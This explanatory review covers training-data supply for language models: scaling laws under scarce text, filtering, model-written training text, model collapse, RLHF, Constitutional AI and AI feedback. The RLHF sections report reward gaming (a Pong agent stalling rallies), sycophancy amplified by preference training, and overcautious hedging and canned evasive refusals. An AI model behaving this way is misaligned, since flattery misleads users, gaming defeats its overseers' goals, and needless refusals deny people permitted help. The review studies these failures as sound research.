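*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied how good a model can get with only 200 million tokens of text and no limit on compute. With standard settings, too many passes over the text raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every update, which makes memorizing harder. The best value for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1, and with this stronger decay, loss kept falling as the models grew.

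They got further gains from an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of large models, large ensembles and strong weight decay. An ensemble takes more compute to run, but when they trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, it kept 83 percent of the improvement. So compute can replace a good deal of text, at least when text is this scarce.

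### A penalty for overfitting

In May 2026, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the damage from overfitting to the scaling law as a separate term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are those of Hoffmann and colleagues, with every repeat counted as fresh text. The last term is a penalty, scaled by the constant P, that grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per distinct token. Suppose a developer replaces four passes over 1 billion tokens with eight passes over half a billion. The model still processes 4 billion tokens, but R rises from 3 to 7 and U halves, so the penalty becomes 4.7 times as large. In a more detailed version of the law, which fits better, the penalty grows faster than R, so each extra pass adds more to the penalty than the one before.

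So beyond some point, a developer should spend extra compute on a larger model and make fewer passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. They worked out the best model under each of three scaling laws, then trained all three.

| Scaling law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
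| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to favor smaller models and more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff's team had borrowed from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in the single-pass runs by Muennighoff's team. Constants fitted to those runs explained 99 percent, and with them the two analyses agreed.

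Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 percent. It also made models worse when they saw each text only once, so it helps only when text is scarce relative to compute. With 250 million distinct tokens, the law predicted that the higher weight decay would help above about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

A month later, Xu and colleagues tried hiding random words in the input as an extra training exercise. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also proposed a scaling law in which a shortage of text worsens larger models' results more. Fitted to runs with up to 300 million tokens, it predicted the results for 400 million with errors about a fifth as large as the standard formula's.

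The number of safe repeats also depends on what else is in the training data. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of scarce text, such as German or mathematics, with plenty of fresh general text in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. In more than 2,000 runs, they found that models could train on the scarce text 15 to 20 times before it stopped helping. The fresh text seems to keep the model from memorizing the scarce text.

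All these experiments were small. The largest model in the three 2026 papers had a few billion parameters, and the laws were fitted using models of at most 1.4 billion parameters and at most 6 billion distinct tokens. The usable web holds more than 10,000 times as much text. There are two reasons to be cautious about applying the results to larger runs. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit faster than ordinary ones, and many large models now have this design. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a small collection of good text may appear once in a trial run but many times in the full run, so the mixture that does best in the trial can be the wrong choice for the full run.

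### Why the best filter depends on compute

A developer with limited good text can repeat it or relax the filter to let in more. At small scale, repeating often works better. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compares 350-million-parameter German models trained on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained for 3.6 passes over a strictly selected set did better than the one trained for a single pass over varied text.

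With more compute, it becomes better to keep a larger share of the data. Sedova and colleagues compared keeping the top 1 percent of a web dataset with using a broader selection from the top 10 percent. After 30 billion tokens, the broader selection gave a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the narrow one, which the model had seen far too often. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best share to keep rose from the top 3 percent in small runs to a predicted 10 or 30 percent at 10^23 FLOP, depending on the dataset.

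In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) removed the filter entirely. They trained models on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did worst on the raw text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on it after enough passes. Some even improved when the researchers added documents with their words in random order, perhaps because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together.

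They estimate by extrapolation that training on all 240 trillion tokens in their Common Crawl collection would beat training on a version filtered with RefinedWeb's rules at about 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining runs they cite, so filtering will remain useful for some time. But the result suggests that text is considered low-quality partly because training on it is not yet worth the compute. If so, the stock of usable text grows as compute does.

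### How much better text has contributed

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured what this work on text has achieved. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public text collection, then trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different datasets aren't comparable.

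At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and better models improved it 3.7-fold. A developer using the 2025 text therefore needed about a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score as with the 2019 text. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold.

The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens, and a run of this size needs only about 6 billion at 20 tokens per parameter. The 12-fold gain therefore probably reflects better text, not just more text. Part of the gain may also reflect the choice of tests, because filters like FineWeb-Edu's select text that helps with multiple-choice questions.

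Patel and Han give several reasons why the result may not hold for large models. GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as their largest runs. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal, whereas a large one can absorb poor text and still learn from the good parts. Large models also need so much text that strict filtering would force dozens of passes over the text that remained. And better model designs may be valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small runs can't measure.

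### The verdict on curated text

A shortage of hand-curated text no longer limits general-purpose models. Developers trained on more than the 10 trillion tokens that were supposed to be the limit, and their models kept improving. They replaced most of the curators' work with rules, classifiers and extra passes over the data, all of which use compute. People wrote the text, though, and they still decide what the filters should look for.

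It is too early to score the forecast for public text as a whole. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest that Mohri and colleagues cite, would use about 41 trillion tokens. With 10-fold overtraining it would use 130 trillion, which is more than the estimated distinct text but well within the stock if repeated text is counted. With 100-fold overtraining, which Patel and Han say some leading models reach, it would use 410 trillion and exceed the central estimate of that stock. Leading developers rarely publish how much text they train on, so we can't tell how close they are to running out. However, Cotra and Denain calculated from OpenAI's published figures for its own models that loss has fallen faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. If public text does run short, developers can train larger models on less of it, in which case compute would become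 the bottleneck, or use text that models have rewritten or generated.

For many languages and specialist fields, the shortage has persisted. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtered web text in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian amounts to about 100 million tokens. Even at the 16-fold ceiling in their formula, that is worth 1.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the amount used to train Chinchilla.

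## Training text written by models

A developer who runs short of public text can have a language model write more. Text that a model has written or rewritten is called synthetic data, and developers make it in two ways. In rewriting, the model restates an existing document in another form, so most of the facts come from the document. In generation from scratch, the model receives only a topic, some keywords or an outline, and writes a story or textbook chapter from what it learned in its own training.

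Generating text from scratch became popular first. DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) traces the method to TinyStories, a set of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote for training very small models, and to Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained on a mix of textbook-style and web text. The best-known public example is Cosmopedia, a collection of more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the open model Mixtral. This method takes a lot of compute because the model has to be large enough to know the subject, and the model's mistakes and gaps in knowledge carry over into the text. Rewriting existing text requires the model to know much less, and by 2025 it had become the more common method.

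### How a rewriting pipeline works

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, built FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens of rewritten web pages. A pipeline like theirs has five steps:

1. Choose the source documents. FinePhrase starts from FineWeb, the filtered web collection.
2. Write a prompt. FinePhrase uses four, which turn a page into a math problem with a worked solution, a list of frequently asked questions, a table with a question about it, or a tutorial.
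3. Run a generator model on every document. For FinePhrase this was SmolLM2, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters, which produced 1.35 billion texts.
4. Discard bad output. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, used only light automatic rules for this.
5. Mix the result with human-written text and train on both. Niklaus and colleagues used equal parts in most of their tests.

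The third step took about 14,700 GPU-hours. Per token, it used roughly 75 times as much compute as rating FineWeb's pages for educational value, but still little compared with training a large model. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a token takes over 120 times as many operations as generating that token with SmolLM2, though the actual gap in compute is smaller, partly because the generator must also read the source page.

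Beyond a certain size, a larger generator doesn't help much. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, a generator with 270 million parameters was too small, but one with 1 billion did about as well as one with 27 billion. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter generator beat a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one did no better than the 8-billion one. DatologyAI compared four generators from different developers, and the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training text. These results suggest that rewriting is a fairly simple skill, and that the model being trained benefits more from the text's new form than from the generator's knowledge.

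Variety seems to matter more than following the prompt exactly. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 math texts each from SmolLM2 and Qwen 3, models of the same size. All of Qwen's texts had a problem and a solution, while only 68 percent of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's text were nevertheless better. The researchers blame repetition, since 115 of Qwen's texts began with the same introduction, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. They didn't test filters, but a strict filter in step 4 that rewarded uniform formatting might do similar harm.

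### Rewritten, textbook-style and natural text compared

Kang and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison of the two methods. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of web text, synthetic text or a mixture. A 7-billion-parameter model generated three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in clear English like Wikipedia's, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters based on keywords from web pages. They then measured each trained model's loss on human-written text from 15 sources.

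Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, but a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast when the training set was large. Training on textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks gave a lower loss than web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks never did.

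The web text in this study was unfiltered, so a developer with a good filter should expect a smaller speedup. In a further search for the best mixture, the share of rewritten text settled at around 30 percent. This number is rough because the search tested 20 and 50 percent but nothing in between.

Niklaus and colleagues found a different optimal share. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Every synthetic share from 10 to 90 percent beat the best web dataset, and scores peaked between 60 and 80 percent. The two teams probably disagree mainly because they measured different things. Learning an unusual style raises a model's loss on human-written text, while many benchmarks consist of questions and answers, a format that much of the synthetic text shares. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data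 with data that matches the test format.

Both teams found that mixing synthetic text with other text works better than using synthetic text alone. The table shows the benchmark averages from Niklaus and colleagues. The best web dataset scored 13.77.

| Format of the rewritten text | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Math problem | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table | 13.74 | 14.83 |
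| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The synthetic formats were strongest on reading comprehension and factual questions, but weak on tests of everyday common sense. Adding web text mostly restored the common-sense scores.

Rewriting can also add to the supply of usable text by salvaging poor pages that a filter would throw away. A model trained only on FineWeb's best pages scored 11.82. Replacing half of those pages with rewritten versions of FineWeb's worst raised the score to 12.99.

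### BeyondWeb

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports some of the largest gains. Its BeyondWeb dataset combines several kinds of rewriting, such as turning pages into questions and answers or making them more instructive. The company describes its method only in general terms. Models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on 180 billion tokens, averaged 63.7 percent on 14 benchmarks when the training mixture included BeyondWeb. The average was 61.1 percent with rewritten text from NVIDIA, 58.6 percent with Cosmopedia and 56.6 percent with web text alone. The model trained with BeyondWeb matched the web-only model's final score after 23 billion tokens.

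That comparison overstates the benefit of rewriting, because the company made BeyondWeb from pages it had already selected for quality and compared it with a lightly filtered web collection. The company's smaller experiments better separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of selection. In each, it trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, keeping half of them as good web text and varying the other half.

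| Second half of the training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same good web text again | 45.5% |
| Lower-quality web text | 45.6% |
| Summaries of the good web text | about 47% |
| Cosmopedia (generated from scratch) | about 47% |
| Lower-quality web text, rewritten | 48.6% |
| The good web text, rewritten | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Rewriting the same pages improved results by 3.7 points more than repeating them. Web page summaries written by an 8-billion-parameter model were about as useful for training as textbooks written by a much larger model, which suggests that much of Cosmopedia's benefit came from denser information.

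In a related test, replacing the repeated text with fresh human text added only 0.7 points. By this measure, rewriting helped more than doubling the supply of human text. However, the generator was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and some of that knowledge may have ended up in the rewritten text.

### How far rewriting can stretch a small corpus

The team that had studied pretraining with unlimited compute then tested how much rewriting can add when human text is very scarce. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite each document in 200 million tokens of web text up to 32 times. They trained 300-million-parameter models on the originals and the rewrites, and measured loss on ordinary web text, where a question-and-answer style gives no advantage.

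With 32 rewrites per document, loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41. Reaching that loss without rewrites would have taken an estimated 1.48 times as much human text. More rewrites would probably add little. The rewrites average 708 tokens each and total about 3.7 billion tokens. They substituted for an estimated 96 million extra tokens of human text, or one human token for almost every 40 model-written ones.

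The gain rose when the team stopped treating the rewrites as separate documents. Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end, raised it from 1.48 to 1.64 times. In another version, the team cut the original into pieces and had the generator write a passage at each cut explaining how the text so far leads to what comes next. This raised the gain to 1.80 times, with fewer synthetic tokens.

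Megadocs did better partly because models could train on them for about five times as many steps before overfitting. When Kim and colleagues kept the training settings that suited separate rewrites, megadocs still helped, but their lead no longer grew with the number of rewrites. The explanatory passages also let the generator add more information from its own training data, which may account for some of the gain from 1.64 to 1.80.

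### What recent training sets contain

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, pretrained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. To produce synthetic data, the company turns existing documents into examples of reasoning and of using software tools, and uses lists of topics to generate texts that convey knowledge. It changes the data mixture as training goes on.

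| Share of the planned mixture | First stage (6.4 trillion tokens) | Second stage (1.4 trillion) | Last stages (0.14 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 70% | 26% | 10% |
| Academic papers | 17% | 15% | 6% |
| Code | 9% | 19% | 8% |
| Instructions with answers | 3% | 22% | 9% |
| Reasoning | – | 3% | 22% |
| Tool use and other agent tasks | – | – | 26% |

Web text makes up about 60 percent of the total, since the first stage is by far the longest. The later stages focus on material that is rare on the web, such as worked reasoning and records of an AI system carrying out a task. SK Telecom had about 16.2 trillion tokens to choose from, twice as many as it could train on, so compute and time limited this model more than the amount of text did.

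Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. Web pages are the largest component, and the share of synthetic questions and answers, science, mathematics and code grows during training. About 70 percent of the text comes from a collection that NVIDIA released publicly.

Neither company says how much of its text is synthetic, and the amount can't be worked out from the category names. SK Telecom's English web text comes mainly from a version of Nemotron-CC, which is part of the same NVIDIA collection. Niklaus and colleagues report that NVIDIA rewrote 2 trillion tokens for the original Nemotron-CC, so some of what SK Telecom counts as web text was probably written by a model. The two companies' models are otherwise unrelated, but both use NVIDIA's data, so a flaw in its rewriting could affect both.

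### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is that models trained on the output of other models will deteriorate. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text written by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and after several rounds the output was narrow and often nonsensical, a decline they called model collapse.

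A bell curve shows how it happens. Suppose that a "model" consists of just a mean and a variance. In the first round, we fit it to n real measurements. In every later round, we draw n new values from the fitted curve, throw the old data away, and fit again. A sample's values lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small. On average, it shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n each round, so after t rounds

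expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent of the original. A typical run keeps only about 13 percent, because a few runs that keep much more pull up the average. The standard correction for the bias, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, would still leave a typical run with about 36 percent, because the random errors of each round multiply. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Values far from the center, the equivalent of rare facts and unusual phrasing, become very unlikely.

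Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that this depends on each generation's data replacing the last. Developers don't usually delete their old data. Suppose that we instead add each round's 100 new values to a growing pool and fit the curve to all of it. In round t, the new values are only a fraction 1/t of the pool, and the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(nt²):

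expected variance = (1 − 1/n) × (1 − 1/4n) × (1 − 1/9n) × … × (1 − 1/t²n) × original variance

The losses now shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so with n = 100 the total loss never exceeds about 1.6 percent, however many rounds we run. The mean ends up about 0.13 standard deviations off, slightly more than the 0.1 we would expect from the first 100 real measurements alone. By round 100 those measurements are only 1 percent of the pool, but they still keep the result from drifting far. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar bound for linear regression and saw the same pattern in language and image models.

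But the pool is then 100 times as large, and training on all of it costs 100 times as much. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose what to leave out.

Kang and colleagues tested a stronger form of the objection, an earlier claim that even 1 percent synthetic data can cause collapse in a single round of training. They found no such effect for rewritten text. Mixing it with web text gave a lower loss, and a lower estimated minimum loss, than web text alone. Model-written textbooks did show some of the damage that collapse theory predicts, especially in small training sets. One would expect this difference if source documents protect against collapse, because rewrites stay closer than new textbook chapters to something a person wrote.

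Those results cover only one generation of models. Today's generators have often been trained on synthetic text themselves, and newly collected web pages include unlabeled text written by models. Developers can keep their old archives to guard against collapse, but those archives contain no information about later events.

### Can a model add information it does not have?

A more basic doubt is that a model can only write what it has already learned, so its text can't teach another model anything new. Information theory has a precise version of this, the data processing inequality. If a generator knows the world W only through a dataset D, and writes synthetic text S, then

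I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Whatever the generator does, its text can't reveal more about the world than the dataset did.

The inequality is correct, but in practice a rewriting pipeline has more than one source of information. The source document may contain facts that the generator never learned. The generator was usually trained on far more text than the dataset it is rewriting, which may explain part of the gains of DatologyAI and of Kim and colleagues. This helps the model being trained, but the added information still comes from text that other people wrote, so a developer whose generator had already learned from all the available text couldn't gain more information this way.

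Selection also adds information. If a generator writes eight drafts and something outside it picks the best, the choice carries up to three bits (log₂ 8 = 3). That is very little per document, but it is information about quality that the generator may not have had. Developers can select with a classifier, with human judgment, or, in mathematics and programming, by keeping only solutions that pass a program's check.

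Finally, the inequality limits the information a text contains, but not how much of it a model learns. The product of two ten-digit numbers adds no information to the numbers, yet it is useful to anyone who can't multiply them. Similarly, a generator can use compute to work out what follows from a document, or how it relates to another one, and write down the result so that a model can learn it more easily.

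Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, tested this without using a stronger outside model to write the text. They first pretrained a model on a fixed set of documents. They then found pairs of related documents in that set, such as a research paper and code that implements it, and trained the model to write the second when given the first. They had this model write new documents based on the old ones, then trained a fresh model on the old and new documents together.

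A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens by repeating 50 billion tokens of human text averaged 58.3 percent on question-answering tests. Adding the synthetic documents raised this by 1.3 points, while using nearly 10 times as much human text instead raised it by 2.3 points. The synthetic documents therefore provided over half the benefit of the extra human text on these tests, but less than a third of the benefit in predicting unseen web text. The comparison matched only the number of training tokens and did not count the compute needed to write the synthetic documents.

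A model can therefore get more out of the text it has by processing it further, so the strong form of the objection is wrong. A weaker form still holds, because rewriting text can't reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has described.

### The verdict on model-written text

Synthetic text has largely solved the shortage of text in particular forms, such as tutorials, worked problems, and questions and answers. A small model can produce these cheaply from existing pages.

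The total amount of training text is now partly limited by compute, because models can rewrite human-written documents to produce more of it. But once a developer has rewritten everything many times, spending more compute on rewriting helps little, and most of the best mixtures still include a large share of human text. People also still have to write the source documents, the prompts, and the benchmarks used to find which prompts work, and they still have to report new facts.

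It is still unclear how well this works in the largest models. Kang and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues up to 6 billion, and DatologyAI up to 8 billion, while leading models are far larger and train on far more text. The small experiments also disagree about the effect of model size. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated synthetic text less well, but Kim and colleagues found that their rewrites helped more when they made the trained model five times larger. DatologyAI lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 among the large models whose developers have reported using synthetic pretraining text, so developers evidently think it is worthwhile. But no one has published a comparison at that scale between two models that differ only in whether they were trained on synthetic text.

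## Human preference ratings and AI feedback

Developers turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach models which of two answers a user would prefer, because predicting text does not teach this. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Each comparison takes a person's time, so the method created a new potential bottleneck.

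### A model of the rater

RLHF was first used on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari video games without showing them the score. A person watched pairs of clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better clip in each pair. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, and having a person rate all of it would have been "prohibitively expensive". The team instead trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to rate everything else.

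The reward model gives each output a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

The predicted probability that a person picks A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when A leads by 1, and 88 percent when A leads by 2. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual choice. If A leads by 1, this loss is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when the person picks B.

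Christiano and colleagues needed 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. At 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, that took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The reward model therefore already substituted compute for human time, and the team estimated that it cut the feedback needed by a factor of about 1,000. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, not much more than the $25 of computing for an Atari run.

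### From video clips to written answers

Comparing written answers is slower because someone has to read them. Ouyang and colleagues, who used RLHF on GPT-3 to make the InstructGPT models, got more comparisons from each reading by asking contractors to rank four to nine answers at once. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking supplied between 6 and 36, or between 200,000 and 1.2 million across 33,000 prompts. The resulting reward model predicted its raters' choices 72 percent of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (73 percent).

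The language model then learned to write answers that maximize, on average,

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its strength. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 points. The penalty keeps the model's answers near the kind of text the reward model was trained to score.

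Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, the InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3's.

The human data for InstructGPT had cost little compared with pretraining, but researchers doubted that the method would scale. Ouyang and colleagues thought it would be far too expensive to have people supervise models on every task. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that RLHF typically used tens of thousands of ratings, and that developers had to collect new ones whenever they changed what they wanted from the model. Neither team predicted a quantity or a date, so we can't score these worries as forecasts.

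### What a model learns from its raters' mistakes

A reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a model trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit its errors, a problem called reward over-optimization. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the raters' comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced a program that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the rallies went on forever. The reward model was trained only on comparisons of early play and captured only part of the goal. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this, but it requires raters to keep working after the first reward model is finished.

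Even a perfect model of the raters would reproduce their biases, and RLHF can make those biases much stronger. Fully optimizing the objective above multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose two answers are equally accurate and equally likely at the start, but one flatters the user, and raters pick it 55 percent of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, its score is higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, the trained model gives the flattering answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other, or 88 percent of the time.

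*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira et al., 2026) analyzes this effect, and *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites that analysis in a review of the weaknesses of preference data. The amplification of sycophancy is hard to avoid because RLHF is useful for the same reason: it amplifies a slight preference for correct answers into a reliable habit of giving them.

Raters' instructions can have similar effects. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged like this because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. Anthropic's early assistants often gave canned refusals to sensitive questions because its crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. Hiring more raters under the same instructions would not have fixed either problem.

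### How Constitutional AI works

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, set out to train a model to avoid harmful answers without any human ratings of harm. They wrote short principles in plain English, which they called a constitution, and had models apply them:

1. Start with a model that RLHF has made helpful but that has had no training to refuse harmful requests. Give it a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. It usually complies.
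2. Pick one of 16 principles at random, and ask the model to critique its own answer by that principle.
3. Ask the model to rewrite the answer in light of the critique. Do this four times in all, picking a principle at random each time.
4. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.
5. Have this new model write two answers to each harmful prompt.
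6. Show both answers to a feedback model, together with a principle from a second set of 16, and ask which answer is better. One of these principles asks what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The feedback model's probabilities for the two answers, such as 0.7 and 0.3, become the label.
7. Train a reward model on these labels and on human ratings of helpfulness. Then run reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

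The critiques in step 2 were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique made almost no difference. Using more principles didn't noticeably improve the harmlessness scores, though it made the answers more varied. The model had probably learned from its pretraining text what people consider harmful, so it needed only a prompt to apply that knowledge.

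Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harm, and it was almost never evasive. However, the comparison favored this model because the human ratings came from a period when raters rewarded evasiveness, whereas Anthropic told the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer answers that explained a refusal. New human ratings under the new instructions might have closed the gap, but collecting them would have taken much longer than editing a principle.

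Over-optimization occurred here too. Models trained for too long became overly harsh, or responded to most harmful prompts by telling users that "you are valid, valued, and cared for." Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction reduced this. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it almost always assigned one option a probability near 100 percent, which led to more extreme answers. Limiting its probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent made the answers less extreme.

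People still did a lot of the work:

| Input | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for revising, 16 for comparing | – |
| Harmful prompts for steps 1 to 6 | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | – |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | – | 182,831 |
| Comparisons to test the trained models | 18,409 | – |

Human ratings therefore made up about 43 percent of the reward model's training data. The helpful model in step 1 had also learned from human ratings, and the researchers wrote example critiques and revisions by hand. AI feedback had replaced people for one type of rating, probably one of the easiest to describe in a few sentences.

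### AI feedback against human feedback

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared AI and human labels under equal conditions, which Bai and colleagues hadn't done. They called training with AI labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They took existing sets of human comparisons and had PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, label the same pairs. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and used each to train a copy of the same small model. Human raters compared the two copies' outputs directly.

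| Comparison | Summaries: first model's win rate | Helpful dialogue: first model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback vs. starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback vs. starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback vs. human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback from a small labeler vs. starting model | 68% | – |
| Direct AI scores vs. starting model | 74% | 66% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback in this table is statistically significant. In a separate test, raters judged 88 percent of answers from the model trained on AI feedback to be harmless, compared with 76 percent for the model trained on human feedback and 64 percent for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Adding AI labels to the human ones did not improve on human labels alone, which suggests that the two contained much the same information.

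In the last row of the table, the labeling model scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model in between. This avoids the problem seen in Pong, where the reward model goes out of date as the trained model changes, but it takes more compute during training because the labeling model has to score every answer.

On summaries, the AI labels matched the human ones 78 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73 to 77 percent agreement between people on that dataset. But they kept only pairs on which the human rater was confident, so the 78 percent somewhat overstates the agreement. The best rates were 69 percent on helpfulness and 72 percent on harmlessness. The smallest labeler matched people on only 63 percent of summary pairs, yet the model trained with its labels did nearly as well as the one trained with the largest labeler's. Reinforcement learning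 seems to work despite many wrong labels if the errors don't all favor the same thing.

Errors that consistently favor the same thing are more dangerous, and a single judge is likely to repeat them across the whole dataset. Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2's choice could depend on which answer came first, especially in its smaller versions, so they asked every question twice with the order reversed and averaged the results. This works for a known bias, but they warn that unnoticed biases could pass into the trained model and grow stronger there.

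One remedy for bias in AI labels is to have people rate a small sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes work on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a few good human ones. With a thousand human ratings, a developer can estimate to within about 3 percentage points how often people prefer the longer answer, for example. The developer can then correct millions of AI labels for a length bias, but only if someone already suspects that bias.

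### How reliable are human ratings?

AI labels only have to be as good as the human ratings they replace, and those are quite noisy. Suppose that one answer in every pair is better, and that raters make mistakes independently and equally often. Two raters who are each right with probability p will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². InstructGPT's raters agreed 73 percent of the time, which implies that each was right about 84 percent of the time. A majority vote of three raters would be right 93 percent of the time, but it would cost three times as much and would not correct biases that all three share.

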